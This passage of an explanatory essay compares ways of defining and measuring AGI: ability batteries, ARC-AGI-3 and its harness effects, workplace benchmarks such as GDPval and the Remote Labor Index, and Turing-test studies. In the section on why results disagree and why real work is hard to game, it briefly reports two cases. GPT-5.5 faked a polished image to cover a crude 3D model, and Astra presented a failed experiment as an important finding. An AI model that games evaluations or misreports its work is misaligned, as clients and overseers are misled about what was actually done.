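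The choice of rule also matters less to the definition than Fourati implies. Each ability has a maximum of 10 points, so a system can reach 100 only with full marks in all ten, and every rule then gives 100%. Superhuman mathematics can't bring a system with poor memory to 100. The rule changes how far from 100 a system appears to be, so it matters to a forecaster who extrapolates the rise from 27 to 57, or to anyone tempted to treat 90 as close enough.

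### Whether human tests suit machines

Intelligence tests are useful for assessing people because they predict how someone will do at things the tests don't cover. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor *g*. It typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's test scores, and it predicts how people do at school and at work. If AI has no such factor, a system could pass all ten parts of a test battery designed for people and still lack abilities that any person with the same scores would have.

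Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, examined whether a single number can describe AI models' scores across benchmarks. The study treated each model as a person taking tests and each benchmark as a test, and it covered 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. The more variation this sum captures, the better a single number describes all the scores.

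AI appears to have a stronger general factor than people do, though part of this reflects progress over time. Among nineteen models with scores on all five of the main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, writing short programs and graduate-level science, one component explained 90% of the variation. Later models tend to do better than early ones on all of these, and when Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, the figure fell to 77%.

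Krakauer then split the models by release date, using four of the benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Variation explained by one component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation for the rise and fall in the title is that developers first improved their models by making them bigger, which helped with every task, and then began building models that specialise in long chains of reasoning.

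The evidence for this fall is weak. The last row has four models, which can differ along at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Krakauer acknowledges that the data can't confirm a second factor. Another possible explanation is that by late 2024 the best models were close to full marks on several of these benchmarks, which left little variation to explain. When Krakauer instead added the models to a single pool in order of release, one component explained more than 90% of the variation throughout.

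Krakauer also found that once the general factor is removed, most benchmarks correlate negatively with each other, as though models were trading one skill for another. Much of this effect comes from the arithmetic. All five benchmarks count about equally towards the general factor, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero. If these remainders vary by similar amounts, the correlations between them average about −0.25, close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

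Even a strong general factor in AI might not mean what it means in people. Krakauer points out that models are not independent individuals. Each developer designs the next model to beat the last, different developers train on much of the same internet text, and developers optimise for known benchmarks. Any of these could make scores rise together without a shared ability behind them. In a 2024 study of 591 models that Krakauer cites, Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variation, and concluded that it was better described as achievement than as intelligence.

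The same test can also measure different things in a person and a machine. A person repeating a list of digits has to hold it in mind, while a language model given the list as text still has it in its input when it answers.

Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this objection by testing many narrow abilities separately, since a system can often get through a broad task by using a strength to cover for a weakness. If a system can pass a particular test without the ability it is meant to measure, a tester can replace that test. Their definition is also useful without a general factor. An assistant that forgets its client's corrections every day has a defect, whether or not that defect correlates with others. But without a general factor, a high score doesn't justify assuming that a system can do things nobody has tested.

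### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC-AGI tests, has a more basic objection to scoring abilities. As Krakauer summarises it, benchmarks measure skill, and a developer can make a system skilled with enough training data without giving it any general ability to reason. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet proposed defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills.

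Suppose two programs each win 60% of the time at an unfamiliar card game, one after 50 practice games and the other after 5 million. A test of skill gives them equal scores, but Chollet's definition ranks the first far higher because it needed much less experience.

The comparison also depends on what each program knew before it practised. If the designer of the first program had built in a winning strategy, 50 games would be unimpressive, because most of the skill would be the designer's. Chollet therefore counts prior knowledge as well as practice, and gives more credit for tasks that differ from anything the system has encountered. Legg and Hutter's formula rewards success across many environments, but doesn't lower an agent's score for prior knowledge.

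ARC Prize uses this idea to define AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. To compare a machine's efficiency with a person's, a tester must give both roughly the same starting knowledge. The ARC-AGI tests try to do this by using no language and no facts about the world. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, limits the required knowledge to "Core Knowledge priors", which are basic ideas that people acquire very early, such as that objects persist and can be counted.

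In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games. At each step, the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a set of permitted moves, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. The player has to discover everything else, including the goal, by experiment.

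The score compares the number of moves a system makes on each level with the number a person needs on a first attempt. A system gets 100% only if it finishes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline. A system that eventually wins by trying everything scores badly, as Chollet's definition requires.

The foundation often mentions that humans can solve 100% of the tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that for ARC-AGI-2, this meant that at least two members of the public solved each puzzle, out of between two and ten who attempted it. No one person had to solve them all. For ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48%. A system that scores 60% may therefore be better at these games than a typical person, even though it is well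 short of "human" performance as the test defines it.

### How test conditions changed the scores

AI systems' scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test released in March 2026, rose from below 1% to nearly 100% within six months. That spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. In September, Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between moves.

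Part of that rise came from the test conditions. OpenAI's engineers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, could barely play simple games. They found that the standard harness (the software connecting the model to the game) deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and summarise long records instead of cutting them off. On the public games, the score nearly tripled and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

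Zeng and colleagues went further without changing the underlying model. Their harness, Schema, has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan.

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's, with reasoning kept and long records summarised | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

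Schema's score is somewhat inflated, because its designers used more reasoning to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. These reruns can't account for most of the 57-point gap.

Chollet's definition helps decide which of these scores to count. Schema's designers supplied a strategy for figuring out unfamiliar games, which is prior knowledge, so they deserve some of the credit. Letting a model remember its own thoughts gives it no knowledge of the games. Chollet makes a similar distinction. The Decoder reports that he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer, provided testers report the settings and the cost.

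By this standard, 99.9% is a fair measure of how well Astra learns a game. The 62.7% also measures how well Astra copes when it loses its reasoning after every move and has to rely on its notes. ARC Prize found Astra unusually good at this skill, as it invented a compact shorthand for recording where objects were and which moves to make next.

The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons.

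| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning state preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

When both harnesses use the same effort setting, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high. In the bottom row, the model does no private reasoning, so there is none to preserve, yet the gap is still more than 60 points. This suggests that a large part of the gap comes from the other difference between the harnesses, which is how they handle a long record. Preserving the state was also cheaper in every row. At maximum effort, the run cost $17,332 instead of $26,098.

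Test conditions can even change which model scores best. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Under the standard harness, however, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Fable 5.2, which puts OpenAI's model about 11 points behind Anthropic's. Readers of an announcement may not learn which test conditions apply. For example, the opening summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the 99.9% score without naming the harness.

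### What the games leave out

A near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 meets only part of ARC Prize's own definition of AGI. The definition also includes the phrase "as efficiently as a human", but doesn't specify how to measure efficiency. At maximum effort with its reasoning preserved, Astra used 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline, on average. However, it was more expensive than the human testers, whom ARC Prize paid about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra's best run cost $18,817, enough to pay for more than 1,400 human attempts. ARC Prize also estimates that a human brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game.

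The ARC-AGI-3 score also leaves out training, which is a bigger omission. It counts only moves within the game, whereas Chollet's definition counts all the experience that went into a skill. Astra had already been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The foundation makes the games unfamiliar and keeps the scored ones private, so that knowledge from training should be of little direct help. This works only as long as developers can't produce many similar games to train on.

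A specialized system can also do well on tests of this kind. Faisal reports that a network trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a leading language model, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The stronger of the two GPT-5 versions that Fourati cites scored about 18%, though possibly on a different set of puzzles. Nobody would call the small network more general than GPT-5. A system can do well on unfamiliar puzzles of one type and be unable to do anything else.

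The "any skill" part of the definition remains the hardest to test. The foundation says the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will focus on whether AI can come up with new ideas as well as apply existing ones.

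## Defining AGI by economic results

Employers already pay people for work that has no fixed rules or single right answer, so some definitions of AGI use that work, or its economic results, as the standard. People discussing these criteria often conflate four things: the ability to do paid work, the work that people have actually handed over to AI, the money AI earns, and change in the whole economy.

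A hospital could buy software that reads scans better than its radiologists and still hand over none of the work, because the law requires radiologists to read every scan. A shop could replace its telephone staff with a chatbot that is worse at the job but much cheaper. The chatbot's maker could then grow rich while the national economy grew no faster.

### Ability, use, money and growth

In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an *employment test* to replace the Turing test. To pass, AI programs would have to be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and researchers could track progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. Nilsson argued for general systems that people could teach, much as they train a new employee, rather than a separate program for each job. The test measures ability, so AI programs could pass it before any employer had used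 them.

The amount of work handed over to AI depends on what employers and customers choose. The writer Dan Shipper's definition, under which AGI exists once it makes economic sense to keep an AI agent running continuously, partly fits this category. Layoffs are another rough measure. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count in which companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. But companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count leaves out companies that use AI instead of hiring.

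The best-known test based on money comes from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. In 2023 he proposed giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. It would have to find a product people want, arrange for a manufacturer to make it, negotiate prices and run the marketing, all with little human help. Suleyman called this level of ability "artificial capable intelligence" and considered it somewhat short of AGI.

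A single success at Suleyman's test could be luck. Suppose a business strategy has a 10% chance of multiplying the money by ten and otherwise loses all of it. On average it makes no profit, but if 20 copies of an AI each try it, there is an 88% chance that at least one reaches $1 million. A tester would have to fix the number of attempts in advance and count the failures. Profit also depends on competitors. If a thousand sellers use the same AI to look for the same gaps in the market, an AI that passed the test last year could fail it this year without getting worse. The $100 billion profit figure that Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed on has a similar weakness, since a company's profits depend on its rivals and prices as well as its technology.

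Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined *transformative AI* in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition doesn't require general ability. Several narrow systems, such as one for designing drugs and another for running factories, could together be transformative. A general system would not meet the definition if nobody adopted it.

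Some researchers replace the historical comparison with a growth rate. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used a rise in world economic growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. An economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% growth and in less than three at 30%. A statistician can check this version, but it is much stricter than the comparison with the industrial revolution suggests. In a 2025 essay for their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that growth in the industrial revolution averaged less than 3% a year and was remarkable because it lasted for decades. If AI raised growth to 5% for fifty years, the economy would become more than eleven times as large without the AI ever meeting Cotra's threshold.

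Nothing on that scale has happened yet. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* uses American payroll records to compare employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Overall, employment trends in the two groups have differed modestly since the release of ChatGPT. The difference is clearer among workers aged 22 to 25, who made up 7.4% of employment in the sample in November 2022.

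### OpenAI's definition, phrase by phrase

OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", though each phrase is open to interpretation. In the Charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to AGI first. The definition is still in use. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it said the model probably marked the start of AGI (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*).

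The phrase "highly autonomous systems" excludes a program that drafts contracts for a lawyer to correct, and probably includes one whose contracts need only a signature. It is unclear whether the phrase covers cases in between, such as an AI programmer whose work a person checks twice a day. Because "systems" is plural, a thousand specialised programs, each good at one job, could meet the definition together, although none of them would be general.

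**"Outperform humans"** could mean doing better, faster or cheaper work. Cost matters because many tasks already don't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2, as Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. An AI that merely matches people's quality and speed outperforms them only if cost counts and it is cheaper. "Humans" could mean the typical worker in each job or every worker. Narayanan and Kapoor read it as every worker, which is far harder to satisfy.

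The phrase "economically valuable work" includes plumbing, nursing and farming, because people pay for them. Many people who use the definition restrict it to computer work without saying so.

"Most" naturally means more than half, but it is unclear what should be counted. As a hypothetical example with invented figures, suppose an economy has only three occupations, each with ten tasks, and every worker earns the same hourly wage.

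| Occupation | Workers | Weekly hours each | Hourly pay | Tasks AI does better | Share of hours on those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call-centre agent | 40 | 20 | $15 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Programmer | 20 | 40 | $75 | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Care worker | 60 | 40 | $20 | 2 of 10 | 10% |

AI's share of the work depends on the unit:

| What "most" counts | AI's share | More than half? |
|---|---|---|
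| Tasks on the list | 67% | Yes |
| Jobs that AI can do completely | 33% | No |
| Hours worked | 42% | No |
| Wages paid | 54% | Yes |

AI does well on the count of tasks because the list gives ten tasks to each occupation, however many people work in it. It does well on wages because programmers are highly paid. Leaving out physical work would make an even bigger difference. Without the care workers, AI's share would be 90% of tasks, 67% of jobs, 90% of hours and 83% of wages, so it would pass by every measure.

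### How researchers measure ability at work

Nobody has tested AI on most economically valuable work. *A benchmark map of the US economy*, by the data company Mercor, matched 29 benchmarks to the US government's list of 923 occupations. Only 208 had a task with at least five test questions. Coverage was good for computing and mathematics (29 of 36 occupations) and poor for healthcare practitioners (12 of 89). Three tests illustrate how researchers sample the work they are able to test.

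GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests AI on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product (EconoTimes, 2026). The occupations are mostly digital, which OpenAI defined as having at least 60% digital tasks, weighted by importance and frequency. Experienced professionals based the test's tasks on real products of their work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation then compare the AI's version with a human expert's, without knowing which is which.

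When GDPval came out, the best model equalled or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Anthropic's Claude did so on tasks that make up much of the work of software developers, editors and government grants managers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that by April 2026 the share of wins and ties was 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Including ties overstates how often AI outperforms people in the Charter's sense. OpenAI's announcement of Astra gave no GDPval score.

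Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from whole freelance projects. They hired 358 freelancers through the platform Upwork and bought work they had already done, including the brief, the input files and the finished product. After checking these projects and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI gets the brief and the input files, and human evaluators decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The percentage of projects that pass is the *automation rate*.

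When the Remote Labor Index launched, the best AI had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the rise probably came from better test conditions. The original limit was $30 of computing per project, according to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The later round allowed $150 for Fable 5, supplied more than 30 professional programs, and added a second AI that criticised each draft for the first to revise.

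It also matters here whether results are counted in projects or dollars. Fable 5's 15.8% is about 38 projects. A few expensive projects raised the average price to $633, far above the median of $200. If all 38 had been priced at the median, Fable 5 would have earned $7,600, or about 5% of the roughly $144,000 on offer.

Epoch AI tests models on its own employees' work. Its *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposes picking tasks that someone does regularly and retrying them as models improve. When Epoch's Anson Ho first tried this on his own job, the AI failed every task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for six models. None met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly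 tie on Epoch's benchmark index.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch's work test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations | 240 freelance projects | Regular tasks at one research organisation |
| Standard for success | At least as good as an expert's version | At least as good as a professional's, and acceptable to a client | Everything Epoch expects of an employee |
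| Recent top result | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Fable 5) | No tasks passed; Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% |

### Why the results disagree

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare AI with a professional and count a tie as a pass, so different pass marks can't explain much of the gap.

The kind of work explains the difference better than the length of the projects. The Center for AI Safety found that models did not do worse on projects that took people longer. They could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long coding jobs in minutes. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration, at which language models are strong. Their own projects more often require an AI to operate design software and deliver a consistent set of files. When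 Scale Labs examined failures by earlier models, 46% of the failed projects had amateurish work and 36% were incomplete. Some had inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next.

Neither sample represents all work. The Remote Labor Index excludes work that involves talking to clients, such as tutoring, and work whose results take months to appear. It also excludes back-end programming, which AI may do well but which is hard to judge on the evaluators' web platform. These exclusions could make AI look better or worse than it is. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose not to represent the whole economy. They test fields where they expect AI to earn the most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and leave out government, real estate and insurance. Their best model scored 12%. Testing these fields is a reasonable way to track the strongest models,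 but it provides weak evidence about "most" work.

Scores also depend on whether a tester gives partial credit. In Epoch's results, Fable 5.2 met 82% of the standards but completed none of the tasks. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark that simulates office projects lasting several weeks, Fable 5 met the largest share of the criteria but met all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

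When an AI gets only part of a task right, an employer often can't use that part. Hong and colleagues describe how, in Epoch's October tests, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. Astra then reported this as an important finding about the models. A researcher would have had to notice the mistake and run the experiment again. The number of completed tasks is therefore a better measure than partial credit for judging whether AI can do jobs on its own. Partial credit is more useful for predicting when AI will be able to complete the tasks.

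### The case for an economic criterion

Workers want to know whether employers will still need them, and governments that tax wages want to know whether the revenue will last. They can't learn this from an AI's score at repeating digits or finishing a puzzle. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize the Charter's definition but agree that it is potentially very useful for this reason. AI that outperformed everyone at most economically valuable work would undoubtedly matter.

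It is also hard for an AI system to succeed at real work just by preparing for a test. One project in the Remote Labor Index required a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 built a crude model and then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture. An evaluator who opened the 3D file could see the trick, but an AI judge might have missed it. The Center for AI Safety found that its own AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.3%.

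Developers can still train a model on work similar to a benchmark's tasks, but if the sample of work is broad enough, this is hard to distinguish from teaching the model to do the work. If a model trained on ten thousand varied freelance projects does well on new ones, clients get what they wanted.

Earnings are easier to game than completed work. A company can raise its profits through a monopoly, and an AI that has to make $1 million might find fraud the quickest way. Morris and colleagues raised a similar worry about Suleyman's test because its only target is profit.

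### Whether the definition describes a system or the world

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that outperforming people at most work is a property of the world and not of an AI system. Whether AI can do a job depends on how organisations use it, what other technology they have and what the law permits. They give the example of a medical researcher, a role no AI can fill, however capable it is, because society won't let AI run large experiments on people without human oversight. They therefore call it a category error to test a system in a laboratory and ask whether it outperforms people at their jobs.

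One reply is to define AGI by what a system could do if people gave it the same access and authority as a human worker. This fits Morris and colleagues' principle that potential counts without deployment. A surgeon who moves abroad may wait years for a licence, but she still knows how to operate. Nilsson's test already takes this form, because it requires only that programs be able to do the jobs.

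A new AI system, however, has no track record like the surgeon's. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no test can reproduce the messiness of real workplaces, so nobody will know whether a system could automate most work until people have tried using it widely. They expect that to take decades, as it did with electricity and computers.

This is a good reason to distrust a claim, made on the day a model is released, that it meets the Charter's definition, but a weaker reason to give up testing. Epoch's tests already include gathering context and using an organisation's own standards, and they detect failures that ordinary benchmarks miss. Some limits that seemed to come from the workplace have also turned out to be limits of the models. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor noted that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel. OpenAI now advertises Astra for filling in tax forms and booking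 appointments.

A government can also use the definition as a description of the world. A ministry deciding when to change its tax system needs to know how much work AI is doing, and it can wait for the statistics, but a safety team has to decide whether to release a model before those statistics exist.

### Unpaid work and changing jobs

Economic criteria leave out unpaid work. Two neighbours who look after their own children add nothing to national income, but the same care would count as a job if each paid the other to do it. An AI that could do every office job but could not comfort a frightened child might therefore meet a definition based on wages.

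Statisticians can partly account for unpaid work by valuing it at what it would cost to hire someone to do it. Paid work also includes jobs in nurseries, cleaning and care homes, so a system that could do nearly all paid work could probably do much of the unpaid kind. This doesn't follow if the definition covers only digital work. Leaving out unpaid work is reasonable when asking who will lose wages, but not when claiming that a machine has general intelligence.

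Jobs also change as AI takes over parts of them. Narayanan and Kapoor call humans "a moving target", because the price of an automated task falls and people move to tasks that AI can't yet do. In the invented economy above, AI is better at work worth 54% of wages. Suppose it takes over all of that work and does the same amount for a tenth of the price. That work is then worth $6,480 a week, compared with $55,200 for everything people still do. AI's share of economic value falls from 54% to 11%, although its abilities have not changed.

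Freelancing may show this kind of adjustment early. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand is shifting as AI use grows and clients are combining skills in new ways. AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours, so AI was creating some work for people as well as changing it.

A definition can fix the work at a particular date so that new jobs don't change the threshold. Karnofsky did this in 2016 with a more concrete definition of transformative AI, as systems that could do, at a cost similar to human wages, the tasks that then made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. The base year has to be fairly recent, because tractors and other machines long ago met the threshold for the work of 1800, when most people farmed.

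## Testing whether people take a machine for a person

In a social test, a judge talks to the system and can raise any subject, so the test doesn't need a list of work fixed at a particular date, as an economic criterion does. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known social test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question "Can machines think?" He thought that answering this question from the ordinary use of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he considered absurd.

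### The imitation game

In Turing's original game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, who sit apart from the judge and are known only as X and Y, and must then say which is which. The man tries to mislead the judge and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place, so that the judge had to tell a machine from a human. The machine does well if judges choose wrongly as often as they do when a man imitates a woman.

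Turing set no number for this pass mark, so anyone who wants one has to run the game with men and women first. He did predict that in about fifty years, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast about machines around the year 2000, not part of the criterion. People have often confused the two. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the organisers of one event used the forecast to announce that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more forgiving.

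### Two readings of the test

*The Turing Test*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, calls one reading of the test inductive. On this reading, success is evidence of an ability inside the machine, just as a fever is evidence of an infection but could have another cause. The judge's role is to detect that ability, so a gullible judge makes the test less reliable.

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot defends a different reading in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022). In a 1948 report, Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends on "our own state of mind and training" as much as on the thing itself. Proudfoot takes this to mean that intelligence, like colour or beauty, partly consists in how observers respond. On this reading, a computer is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average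 judge in the actual world, in a game with no restrictions on subject. The judge is average because Turing said in a 1952 radio discussion that the judges should not be experts on machines. Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might fail, so failing does not show that a machine lacks intelligence.

Proudfoot argues that this explains the odd design of the game. If Turing had only wanted to measure a machine's abilities, he could have given it problems to solve, without deception or a hidden human rival. But the inductive reading can also explain why the contestants are hidden, since a judge who knew which one was the machine might mark it down just for being a machine.

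The readings disagree about what happens when judges improve. Suppose a machine fools people for years, until somebody publishes a question that exposes it every time. On the inductive reading, the judges had overestimated the machine all along. On Proudfoot's, it may have been intelligent and then stopped being so, unless the definition specifies which generation of judges counts as average. Proudfoot does not leave everything to the observer, though. *Turing's Three Senses of 'Emotional'* stresses that the machine's own qualities matter as well. (Neither reading concerns recognising a machine as a person with moral standing, which is a relational matter.)

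### The first models to pass

Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists, ran the three-party game with modern language models. They released their first results in 2025 and published them, with a longer follow-up, as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human contestant. The judge chatted with a human and an AI side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. A typical conversation had only eight messages.

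Some models received a short prompt telling them to convince the judge that they were human, along with background such as recent news. Others also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. As a control, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, often turning a user's statement into a question. The table gives the percentage of games in which the judge picked the machine over the real person, so guessing would produce 50%.

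| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if judges were not significantly better than chance at identifying the human. Both models with personas passed in both groups, and judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they picked the real people.

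That last result is strange. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, argue that a machine should never seem more human than a real person, so a score above 50% means something is wrong with the experiment. Jones and Bergen reasonably answer that judges compare each contestant with their own idea of how people and AI behave, and a machine can fit that idea of a person better than a real person does. They add that the humans might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

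### Longer games

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 people and conversations of exactly 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they tested its successor, GPT-5. Judges judged GPT-5 to be the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

Temtsin and colleagues, who include Proudfoot, got the opposite result with no time limit. Their judges identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine in 36 of 37 games, after an average of about 14 minutes. The researchers suggest that short time limits may explain why models passed in other studies, but their data give little support for this, because judges were not significantly more accurate in longer games. GPT-4-Turbo was also an older model, and their prompt told it to use formal language, whereas slang had worked for Jones and Bergen.

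A newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, passed a test with no time limit in Finland in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had expected it to fail, because Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

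This is weaker evidence than the length of the games suggests. The median judge asked only five questions, and the software gave the model the length of the human's answer so that the model could match it. With 36 games, the result is also statistically compatible with judges being right about twice as often as wrong. The judges' reasons are more informative. In 23 rounds, they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and they were right in only 2.

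### Why passing did not settle the question of AGI

GPT-5 passed the 15-minute test but scored 57 out of 100 under *A Definition of AGI*, with zero for storing long-term memories. A single conversation doesn't show whether a system will remember it next week or can run a three-month project. More questions could fix some of this, but other objections would apply to a conversation on any subject.

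In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation of a certain length and store a good reply for each point in each conversation. When the judge types something, the machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the stored reply. It would talk as well as its programmers do, but all the intelligence would be theirs. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

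Nobody could build Block's lookup table. If a judge had a million sensible messages to choose from at each turn and sent 11 of them, about as many as in the 15-minute games, the table would need 10<sup>66</sup> entries for the last turn alone, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Turing discussed the idea in the 1952 broadcast, and Proudfoot's formula excludes it with the words "in the actual world". This is a good reply to the worry that a real contestant might be a lookup table, but it doesn't refute Block's claim that the inner workings matter. A milder version of his worry applies to language models. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective at exposing them, possibly because the training text contains many descriptions of experiences like falling in love or feeling the wind. We can usually infer that a person who describes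 these things well has experienced them, but we can't infer this about a model.

Another objection is that people readily see minds in simple programs, which is called the ELIZA effect. Judges took ELIZA for a person about as often as they did GPT-4o, although GPT-4o can write software and ELIZA can only rearrange sentences. A test that can't separate these two is a poor measure of general ability. Gullibility explains only part of this result, because some judges thought ELIZA was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

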